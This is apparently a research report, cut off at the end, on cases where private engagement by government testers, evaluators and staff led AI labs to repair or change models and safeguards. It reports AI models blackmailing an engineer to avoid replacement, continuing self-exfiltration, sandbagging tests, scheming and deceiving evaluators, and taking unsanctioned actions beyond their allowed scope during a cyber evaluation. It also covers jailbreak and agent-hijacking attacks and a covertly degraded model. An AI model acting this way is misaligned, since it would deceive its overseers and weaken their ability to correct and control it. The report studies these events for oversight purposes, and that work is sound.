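# When private engagement changed what AI labs did, without a public campaign

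## What counts as a private success, and how to judge one

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. People inside and outside these companies regularly find faults in the models, such as a model explaining how to make a weapon, deceiving its user, or letting an attacker steal data. Whoever finds a fault can publish it or raise it with the lab privately, which this report calls private engagement. A private success is a case in which private engagement led a lab to repair, alter, delay or withhold a system without a public campaign. A public campaign is organised public pressure on the lab over that particular matter, such as open letters, press work, protests or boycotts.

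Many of these exchanges concern safeguards, which are the training, filters, monitoring and account rules a lab uses to try to stop people from misusing a model. Outsiders often learn of an exchange from the system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

### Who can raise a concern, and when

Two government bodies test frontier models for the English-speaking labs: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department. Both do pre-deployment testing, in which they examine a model or its safeguards before customers get the model. They often test a snapshot, a version saved during training, so the lab can still change the model after they report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos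 5, for example, has separate sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's hacking skills, the strength of its cyber safeguards, and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend.

External evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, get involved at about the same stage. They test models or review safety evidence, usually under a confidentiality agreement. They can advise a lab against a release but cannot forbid it. A lab could bind itself to wait for an evaluator's approval, but *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024) judged that unlikely except through regulation.

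Security researchers mostly get involved later, when a model is on sale and they can attack it using the same access as any customer. Some work through a bug bounty, in which the lab pays for reports of flaws, and many follow coordinated disclosure, publishing only after a fix or an agreed deadline.

Staff can object earlier than anyone else because they see a model while it is still in training. Early objections matter more for AI than for most products. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares pre-deployment testing with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, where the main risk is to the buyer. But an AI model can do damage before anyone buys it, if thieves copy it or the lab uses it to build its successor. During that period, an objection has to come from inside the company or from someone it has let in. Government officials can approach a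 lab at any stage, and the lab has more reason to heed their requests than an evaluator's advice, because a government may be able to follow a request with an order.

### Publicity or access

Does any of this private talk move a lab? One common answer is that labs change course only under publicity. Few people defend the claim in so bare a form, but Tyler Johnston comes close. He founded The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter self-governance by AI companies, and he set out his reasons when he launched its first major campaign in 2024. Companies are racing one another and cut corners. Consumers think the risks serious, yet they have no easy way to express that in what they buy. Regulation would be the better remedy, in his view, but it is coming too slowly. He took his model from animal advocacy, where groups threatened to expose particular food companies and won promises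 of cage-free eggs from nearly all the large American ones. (He conceded that whether the companies will keep those promises is an open question.)

Johnston first tried privately emailing Cognition, a start-up that makes an autonomous coding agent and had published no safety policy that he could find. The company didn't reply, so he went to the public. Zach Stein-Perlman sent questions about safety practices to several larger labs. A week later, he had received one reply, from a person writing in a private capacity who answered none of the questions (Stein-Perlman, 2024, *Questions for labs*). He then published the questions.

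These two episodes support a narrower conclusion than the slogan, because both men wrote as strangers asking for information. Neither had found a defect or could rely on a contract or statute. Their unanswered emails are poor evidence of what a lab does when UK AISI gives it a working attack on its safeguards.

A stronger argument for publicity is that companies can drop their promises when nobody is watching. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale by the time its models reached the third. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, argued that the company had dropped this promise by the time it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections, and asked what a commitment is worth if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic answered that a later revision had replaced the 2023 text, that its current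 policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level, and that its board must approve changes. Lovely and Anthropic disagree about whether the change was a retreat, but they agree that the company made it through a procedure it had designed itself. Private engagement has to work within that sort of procedure.

The opposing view is that access achieves more. Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, argued for this view in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. He said that a company of thousands of people does not act with a single mind and objective. Particular people make the decisions, and they are busy and rely on advisers they trust. He argued that a person who wants a safer model should therefore become a "neutral, trusted technical advisor", and earn that trust partly by telling colleagues when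 a supposed danger is scaremongering. Insiders also know which objections a product team will raise, and they can provide finished code as well as arguments, which are all an outsider can offer. Outside groups can get some of the same benefit. Nanda praised METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, for talking to lab staff throughout their research instead of presenting the results at the end.

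Nanda works for a lab, and he was describing how safety techniques get adopted. He did not compare private advice with public criticism. His interviewer raised a concern from Beth Barnes of METR, who thinks technical people often join labs hoping to steer big decisions and then have neither the time nor the political skill to do it. Nanda partly agreed. He said most of DeepMind's safety staff have their effect by supporting a few senior people who deal with the rest of the company.

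*The invisible side of AI governance*, an essay by a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), does make the comparison, but for governments rather than labs. It argues that where three or four officials who all know one another decide everything, an adviser who arrives with a prepared warning can ruin the relationship in one meeting, while one who helps with an immediate problem is consulted when the serious question comes up. Publicity can also discourage the behaviour it aims to produce. In the discussion under *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, one participant worried that a lab that suffers for publishing an imperfect safety policy will say less next time.

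So the disagreement is about whether private engagement or public pressure changes a company's behavior when both are possible. Cases can help answer that, but they cannot settle it entirely. *Corporate campaigns work*, which draws on the same animal-welfare record as Johnston, credits negotiation and pressure campaigns together. A company that concedes in a private meeting may be trying to avoid the campaign that would follow a refusal.

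### The test and the three questions

A case counts as a private success if somebody raised a concern privately, the lab then changed something, no public campaign on that matter came first, and some record links the concern to the change.

A change counts as a private success only if someone first raised a concern privately, because labs often revise their own work without anyone objecting. An employee's objection qualifies, since the people in charge are free to overrule it.

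Requiring a change excludes the many cases in which a lab only listened. A lab can respond to a concern with a meeting, a letter of thanks or a plan and still be far from changing its product. According to Nanda, a safety measure proposed at a company like his has to solve a problem the decision-makers care about, leave ordinary users undisturbed, cost little to run, and fit into software that many other teams depend on. A good idea can fail on any of these points even if nobody rejected the concern behind it.

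If a campaign on the same matter was already running, no observer can tell which pressure the lab responded to. A spontaneous outcry disqualifies a case for the same reason, even if nobody organised it. The words "on that matter" are included because AI labs now work amid constant general alarm, some of it from their own staff, and if that disqualified a case, hardly any recent case would remain. In July 2026, for example, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The statement added to the general pressure on labs but was not aimed at a particular fault in any of them. Publicity that comes after the change does not disqualify a case, and without some of it nobody outside would know that the case existed.

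The record is the hardest condition to meet. Models change from one snapshot to the next, and a filter that appears a week after a tester's report may have been on the lab's schedule for months, so sequence alone proves little. Attribution requires a statement from the lab or the person who raised the concern, a dated document, or reporting that connects the concern to the change. Even people who do this work find attribution difficult. In an essay, the co-founder of CeSIA credited a series of policy outcomes to insider work, then added that CeSIA had not been present for most of the discussions, and partly accepted a colleague's objection that outside pressure had created the opening. According to the same essay, nobody else sees 70% of CeSIA's work. If private work with labs is similar, the recorded cases give a minimum number of successes but can't be used to calculate a success rate.

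Cases that pass still differ a great deal in what they are worth as evidence, and three questions sort them.

The evidence for a private success is strongest when the lab and the party that raised the concern both say publicly that the concern led to the change. It is weaker when only one side says so, and weakest when it comes from unnamed sources. Even agreement between the two sides calls for some caution, because both may benefit from a story that makes the lab look responsive and the other party look influential.

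A private success should be judged partly by the size of the change. A repair removes a fault and leaves the rest of the system as it was. A redesign alters how the model or a safeguard works. An altered release changes who gets the system or what it can do for them. A delayed or withheld release usually sacrifices the most revenue and competitive position, so it is the strongest evidence of what a lab will give up for a privately raised concern. Repairs can be real but shallow. The standard response to a safety problem, according to Nanda, is to train the model on more examples of the behaviour the lab wants, and a fix that engineers rush because the problem is blocking a launch often goes less deep than one they prepared in advance.

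Judging a case requires knowing what other pressures the lab was under. The law may have required the change, a researcher may have set a date for publishing the flaw, or the lab may have been responding to general public alarm. Commercial interest is the easiest pressure to overlook, because many safety faults are also product faults. Nanda's examples include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits the measure that scores it instead of doing the task. A lab has commercial reasons to fix both. A case can still count as a private success when these pressures are present, but each one reduces how much of the change can be credited to the concern raised in private.

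### A reversal that fails the test

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026. Its new safeguards were classifiers, programs that detect requests on risky subjects. When a request touched on cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5 openly passed the user to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. But when a request concerned the development of frontier language models, Fable 5 would keep answering less effectively without the user being told, according to the original system card wording reproduced in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The methods included rewriting the request and steering the model's internal computations. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company estimated this limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

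Anthropic imposed the limit for safety reasons, because it feared speeding up rival developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It hid the limit for a more practical reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reprints a statement to developers in which the company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with few false alarms, and could be released immediately.

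The criticism began within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the practice "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote of "secret sabotage", and a former Anthropic employee who had co-led its work on an AI scientist also criticised it. By 10 June, the day of Goldman's report, Anthropic had announced that it would make the limit visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". From that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers who reach the model through their own software would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic recorded the change in the system card's changelog on 11 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card, says a massive negative reaction got the mistake fixed within 48 hours.

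Anthropic redesigned one safeguard, but it did so after public criticism of it, and neither Goldman's report nor Anthropic's statement to developers mentions anyone raising the matter privately. An employee or early tester may have objected before 9 June, but if so, the objection did not stop Anthropic from releasing the model with the hidden limit in place.

The changelog also shows why a case needs a record of why the lab made a change, as well as what it changed. Anthropic wrote that it had updated the safeguard's behaviour and the passages describing it, but gave no reason. A reader with only that page could just as easily suppose that UK AISI had asked for the revision, and would need the press reports and the critics' posts to rule the case out as a private success.

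The episode is good but limited evidence for the power of publicity. Anthropic gave up the concealment but kept the restriction, although Willison, for one, would have preferred it to drop this class of refusals altogether. The concession was probably easy to make because the visible fallback already existed for other subjects, though the company warned that users might see more false alarms. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to respond, since the people complaining included developers and researchers who used its models, and it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing little more than a week before. Soon after the new arrangement began, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June because of an unrelated US export-control directive.

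## Findings by government testers that led labs to change their safeguards

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of flaws that two government institutes, US CAISI and UK AISI, had found in its products and of what its engineers had changed in response. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Fable 5, by comparison, recorded a change without giving a reason. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers the GPT-5 model and ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and runs programs on a user's behalf. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers the classifiers around models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The institutes worked under voluntary agreements, so the labs did not have to give them access or act on their findings. Outsiders first heard of these flaws from the labs,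 so they could hardly have campaigned over them beforehand.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and used that access to learn how the system was built. It then attacked the version that OpenAI released in July 2025 and found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and to pose as the user on other websites where they had logged in.

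At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because the product's other protections would block any attack. Its team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an agent through hostile text it reads while working. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

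In its post, OpenAI says that CAISI at first mistakenly thought the flaws were unexploitable. CyberScoop, summarising the post in *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, instead reported that OpenAI's own engineers had made that mistake. CyberScoop's version would make the case more impressive, because an outside tester would have overturned the lab's judgment, but OpenAI's post is the better source.

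CAISI found the flaws after ChatGPT Agent had been released to customers. OpenAI did not say when, so outsiders cannot work out how long customers were exposed. CAISI seems to have found something that others had missed. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), several cybersecurity organisations and OpenAI's own staff had attacked the product in parallel during its development, looking for ways to make it leak data.

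The one-day repair is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do for the sake of safety. Any software company would urgently fix a flaw that lets a stranger impersonate paying customers, and OpenAI gave up nothing by fixing it. CAISI's contribution was to find the flaw before anyone is known to have used it.

### OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, and on a problem that no single patch could solve. OpenAI wanted to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. It trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse such requests and added a fast classifier that checks all traffic for biology. Flagged content goes to a monitor, a second model that reasons about whether the content is too dangerous to show. OpenAI also scans conversations to find accounts to ban. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a class of harmful requests.

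OpenAI gave the testers much more access than customers get, including unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the monitor's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before reaching a verdict, which helped them find the monitor's weaknesses faster. OpenAI turned off particular protections on request, including account bans, so that the testers could examine one layer at a time. Real attackers have none of these advantages, and OpenAI pointed out that they would have had much more trouble finding some of the same failures.

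The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations to follow up on UK AISI's findings.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by re-engineering parts of the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers on a particular weakness. It also tested its monitors against a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks and improved the monitors. It changed a number of product settings after UK AISI showed that harmful material could enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. UK AISI found these moderation flaws because it tested the whole product, and a test of the model's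 answers alone would probably have missed them.

OpenAI had disclosed part of this two months earlier, in the system card of 17 July, which reported that UK AISI had found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. The first rounds used an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would share the updated system with UK AISI for further testing, which means it launched ChatGPT Agent without waiting for the results of that testing.

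In the September account, OpenAI reported that UK AISI thought the full set of protections had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, UK AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they set off many automatic warnings while developing one. An outsider who tried the same thing would probably have been banned before finishing.

OpenAI had its own reasons to want strong safeguards by July. As a precaution, it had decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Those rules barred it from launching the product until its internal reviewers judged the safeguards sufficient. UK AISI gave OpenAI specific failures to fix while the company was looking for them.

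OpenAI also recruited 16 experienced outside testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who made 179 submissions. They considered 110 of these unsafe and flagged the other 69 for further review, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. Before release, OpenAI either patched each of these or decided on inspection that its policy allowed the content.

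FAR.AI, an outside testing organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got through some but not all layers of defence. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. It also found that ChatGPT Agent seemed to resist biological jailbreaks better than comparable models it had tested. OpenAI published the warning but did not describe any change made in response. OpenAI says its three biological testing campaigns took more than 5,000 hours, so UK AISI can take credit for the repairs to the flaws it reported but only for part of the general improvement.

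### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks, and continued to provide newer ones. The testers worked on models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on a less protected model and then adapt it to harder ones. They also had the architecture documents, a list of known vulnerabilities and access to the classifiers' scores as they worked. Anthropic and the testers were in touch daily at critical stages.

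The testers found flaws both before and after Anthropic deployed the classifiers. Some early versions let harmful content through when the conversation contained planted false statements, a weakness that Anthropic says it patched. Others missed harmful requests in disguised or broken-up wording, and Anthropic improved its detection and filtering. The testers also built a system that refines attacks automatically and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still working on a response to that attack when it published its account.

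One universal jailbreak, which concealed harmful exchanges from Anthropic's standard detection methods, led to the most substantial change in either company's account. Anthropic chose to "fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture" to address the whole class of weakness the jailbreak had exposed, though it could have blocked only that technique. Neel Nanda's worry that engineers under pressure produce shallow fixes seems not to apply here, at least as Anthropic describes it.

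Anthropic gave less detail about the redesign than OpenAI gave about its routine patches. It did not say which institute found the jailbreak or when, how the new architecture differs from the old one, or whether customers were already using the old one. CyberScoop wrote that the flaw was so severe that Anthropic chose to rebuild its entire safeguard architecture. Anthropic instead said that a patch would have left related attacks open, which could be true even if the flaw was not especially severe.

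Anthropic, like OpenAI, needed these defences for its own purposes, because it had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level of its safety scale. It also runs public bug bounties. Anthropic says that, in its experience, these bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find the complex and subtle flaws. That plausibly explains why the institutes' work justified giving them so much access, though the explanation comes from a company praising its partners.

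### What CAISI and UK AISI confirm

The institutes confirm the general claim but almost none of the details. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short post that accompanied the labs' accounts, UK AISI welcomed those accounts, described its work as finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and referred readers to the companies' websites. It gave no figures, but it agreed that it had needed in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

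CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was more explicit about cause and effect. Its *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published on 25 September, credited CAISI's research and evaluations with concrete security improvements at both companies, though it too referred readers to the labs for details. In *Our 2025 year in review*, published in December, UK AISI's director similarly wrote that his institute's biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, and that the institute had helped to fix critical ones (Beaumont, 2025).

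These cases therefore meet the standard of confirmation by both sides, but only for the claim that testers' findings led to changes. The 50% success rate, the one-day fix, the seven attacks and the restructured architecture are details that come only from the companies. The institutes knew the details and recommended the accounts to readers, so the companies are unlikely to have invented them outright, but they could still have selected what made them look good. A lab writing up a year of collaboration can leave out the findings it has not managed to fix, and the institutes have little reason to complain because they depend on the lab's goodwill for access.

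Both sides also had something to gain from the two September 2025 posts about government testers making popular products more secure. CyberScoop noted that some safety and security experts were asking whether governments and AI companies had lost interest in technical safeguards, and both institutes had dropped the word "safety" from their names earlier that year.

### Why stronger safeguards do not prove that testing worked

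By December 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years and found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. With these jailbreaks, a model answered forbidden requests about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) also shows that some systems had become much harder to break.

UK AISI's main example compares two unnamed models released six months apart. On the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness, which got the model to comply with 98% of harmful biological requests. On the later one, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack, which worked 89% of the time. UK AISI estimates that the later model took about 40 times as much effort.

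The comparison is good evidence that one well-defended model was harder to break than an earlier one. But UK AISI chose only one pair of models and did not say whether its own testers had helped to strengthen the later one. It credited the progress to several company efforts, including safety training, extra monitoring and more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. UK AISI's testing is part of that last effort, along with the work of the companies' internal teams, bug bounties and other contractors, and the data do not show how much each contributed.

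One alternative explanation looks weak, namely that safeguards improved simply because models became more intelligent and so better at recognising an attack. UK AISI checked this against results from a public competition to attack AI agents and found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance (an R² of 0.097, meaning that ability accounts for about a tenth of the variation). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them.

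That conclusion doesn't explain what makes a company put in the effort. In UK AISI's tests, one model's biological safeguards took five hours to break, while its safeguards against another kind of misuse took 10 minutes. The time needed also differed by more than a factor of ten between two recent models from different companies on the same kind of request. These figures fit two explanations. Safeguards may improve where government testers look hardest, or labs that already worry about biological misuse may spend heavily on defences against it and invite testers in as part of the same effort.

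To separate them, someone would have to measure the same system before and after a set of repairs, with everything else held constant, or compare similar labs with and without government testing. OpenAI's account of May to August comes closest to the before-and-after measurement, since it reports that attacks became harder to find while UK AISI and OpenAI worked through them. But OpenAI was also responding to other testers' findings in those months.

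The number of hours needed to break a safeguard depends on the attacker as well as the defence. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. A safeguard that took an expert seven hours to break in 2025 may now take a program much less effort, even if the lab has not weakened anything.

British officials have claimed more than this evidence supports. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that UK AISI's work strengthens safeguards in real systems and helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic support the first part, but the factsheet gives no example of the second, such as a release that a company postponed or restricted. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Computer Weekly that the government works with developers to find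 and fix vulnerabilities before the systems are widely used. That describes UK AISI's work on prototypes fairly well, but CAISI found the two ChatGPT Agent flaws when the product was already on the market.

### The tests of 2026

In 2026 the institutes' published findings shifted towards what models can do and how they behave, which a lab cannot patch in a day. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not generally available, and found a large improvement in carrying out simulated multi-step cyberattacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well. One simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, a news account of the results, Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. On the hardest of UK AISI's separate tasks,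 GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%.

The two companies had made different decisions about access to very similar capabilities. When UK AISI's findings on GPT-5.5 appeared, Willison (2026) pointed out that anyone could already use that model, unlike Mythos. If a certain score on UK AISI's tests were enough to make a lab hold a model back, the two models should have received similar treatment. UK AISI does not claim in its summary of the Mythos findings that they influenced Anthropic's decision on access, and the difference between the companies suggests that each followed its own policy.

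The best documented safeguard finding of the year also came from UK AISI's testing of GPT-5.5. In six hours, UK AISI's researchers developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic requests. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards. UK AISI could not verify how well the final safeguards worked because the version it had for testing was misconfigured.

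Like the 2025 cases, this was a repair in response to a private finding, but outsiders know less about whether it worked. In 2025 UK AISI went back and attacked the strengthened prototypes, while here the only assurance about the final version comes from OpenAI. CAISI also tested GPT-5.5, and the system card has separate sections on its biological and cyber evaluations. UK AISI has no comparable public account of a change that followed from them.

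By the time it previewed GPT-5.6, OpenAI was describing jailbreak repair as an ongoing routine. It says its staff reproduce each reported jailbreak, reduce the risk and test again, and that they keep doing this while customers are using the model. Such a routine makes repairs more likely and launch delays less likely, because a lab that plans to keep fixing jailbreaks after launch need not postpone the launch just because another one is found.

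On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), however, reports that Astra is better aligned than the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be true, because a model may behave better in ordinary work but worse in a cyber test designed to elicit misbehaviour.

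OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 25 days before UK AISI published its finding. OpenAI may have heard of the finding privately before then, but nothing in the public record connects it to a change in the release. OpenAI updated the system card on 29 September, the day after UK AISI published, to add a product built on Astra. No changelog entry up to that date mentions a finding by UK AISI.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not comply with its new, stricter controls. In the system card, it attributed those controls to two things other than government testers' findings: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents attacked another AI company's systems during a cyber evaluation, and its own judgment that Astra might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its framework. OpenAI also credited its own investigation with the final conclusion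 that Astra had reached that level.

### The notice of 3 August

UK AISI raised another concern with OpenAI privately that summer, after one of its own tests went wrong. On 25 July 2026, it began a routine evaluation in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the labs' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. Three days later, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the runs within about an hour.

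UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected the code. The other two actions came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol. It used a credential that another lab's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside services, and exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The server setup did not work, and UK AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

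According to OpenAI (2026), UK AISI told it about the two actions on 3 August. UK AISI published its findings the next day, so by OpenAI's dates the exchange stayed private for about a day. OpenAI had published the system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July and could no longer delay that release. It promised to review how it handles outside testing, including when testers may have internet access or lowered safeguards, how they monitor the models and how quickly they report an incident. It announced no change to GPT-5.6 Sol or to who could use it.

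Most of the promised changes were to the tester's own practices. UK AISI promised to restrict internet access in its simulated networks, monitor evaluations while they run and check that agents can complete their tasks by the intended route. It had misconfigured some of the instructions, so agents wrongly believed they had to go outside the permitted area. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made so far. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered the incident and others found by a second testing organisation, which OpenAI identified as Irregular, a private firm. Irregular's misconfigured test had let a model break into a real website. Irregular also paused its evaluations and added safeguards to its test environment.

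OpenAI's response was reasonable, since the testers had removed protections that customers cannot remove. But a model had also pursued a goal by means nobody had authorised, and UK AISI did not think its own errors fully explained that. Some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions. This part of the finding concerned the models, and neither UK AISI's report nor OpenAI's statement identifies a resulting change to a model or a release.

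### Whether government testing has delayed a release

The record of government testing includes many repairs and one redesign, but no lab is known to have postponed a release because of what CAISI or UK AISI told it. This doesn't prove that none has. Labs can often fix a problem found in a prototype before the launch date, in which case early testing makes a delay unnecessary. If a lab did delay a launch by a week to defend against an attack UK AISI had found, probably only the lab and the institute would know. Neither would have a strong reason to disclose the delay, since the lab would be publicizing a problem and the institute would be revealing a partner's plans.

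Some direct evidence, though, suggests that labs don't delay a release because a check is unfinished. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent with a promise to let UK AISI test the updated system later. GPT-5.5 was generally available when UK AISI reported that it had been unable to verify OpenAI's final safeguards. In both cases OpenAI accepted the institute's findings and made repairs, but it did not require the institute to confirm that the repairs worked before making the product available.

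## Advice from independent evaluators, as recorded in system cards and reviews

UK AISI and CAISI mostly reported faults for labs to fix. In 2025 the external evaluator Apollo Research was much blunter and advised Anthropic not to deploy the model it had tested, either to customers or inside the company. Anthropic published that advice in the May system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and then released Claude Opus 4.

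### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic says it hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo tested an early snapshot of Opus 4 in artificial scenarios to see whether it would scheme, or secretly work against the people in charge of it. This work was separate from the government institutes' attacks on the classifiers around the model.

The snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes kept up a deception when questioned about it. In some runs it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-spreading worms. It could also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, when it learned that a high score would get it withdrawn.

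Apollo did not think these attempts would have worked. It judged the snapshot too weak to cause a catastrophe by scheming, and found it less capable than two older Claude models at sabotaging other AI models. It still advised against deployment because the snapshot schemed so often when deception was useful.

Anthropic wrote that these findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had seen. Its staff had found that early snapshots would follow almost any instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places at the start of an interaction. One snapshot, told by its system prompt to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, looked for sellers of weapons-grade nuclear material. Others gave advice on attacking major infrastructure.

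Anthropic thinks this obedience explains most, but not all, of Apollo's results. Most of Apollo's scenarios used a system prompt telling the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt. Anthropic also pointed to artificial details, such as a company called SocialMedia Co., which make it hard to say how often the model would scheme in real use. These criticisms are fair, but they can't explain why the snapshot behaved so much worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic accepted this and called the increase "highly concerning".

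While investigating the obedience, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out of training the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset but does not think the omission was the only cause, and it had to make several other changes to its training methods before the problem was largely under control. In one of its tests, a system prompt asked the model to run a medical-advice app that sold sham products. Early snapshots almost always complied, but the final Opus 4 complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

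Anthropic also traced some odd behaviour to its own published research. The training data included about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment on deceptive AI, and an early snapshot sometimes acted like the character in them. Anthropic added training examples that removed most of this behaviour.

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model when it published the system card. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, it believed that the final model behaved roughly like other models already on the market. That may well be true, but Anthropic alone judged that the problem Apollo had found was fixed. Anthropic put Opus 4 under third-level protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction, not because of Apollo's findings.

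Some related behaviour remained in the final Opus 4. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when the replacement was said to share its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model no other way to survive. If the model believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic had added training against this only very late, so the behaviour was still largely present at release. The company judged that none of this amounted to a major new risk, because the model rarely started such attempts, made no effort to hide them and was bad at carrying them out.

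Anthropic did not release that snapshot, as Apollo had recommended, but it had little reason to release it anyway. The snapshot was an early one, Anthropic was testing and altering the model throughout fine-tuning, and its staff say they had already seen the same fault. Anthropic does not credit Apollo with the repair and gives no dates showing who noticed the problem first. The case therefore fails the test for a private success, because no record links Apollo's concern to the change.

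Apollo still contributed something, because it had run similar tests on other companies' models and could tell Anthropic that this snapshot was the worst it had seen. A second opinion may also have made the problem harder to play down inside the company, although nobody has said so. Anthropic also published a recommendation against deploying its own product, which it could have left out.

The advice against internal use is harder to assess because Anthropic, where it reports the recommendation, does not say whether it kept its staff from using the snapshot. This matters because withholding an early version from sale does not prevent the damage a model can do inside a lab.

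### The review of OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss

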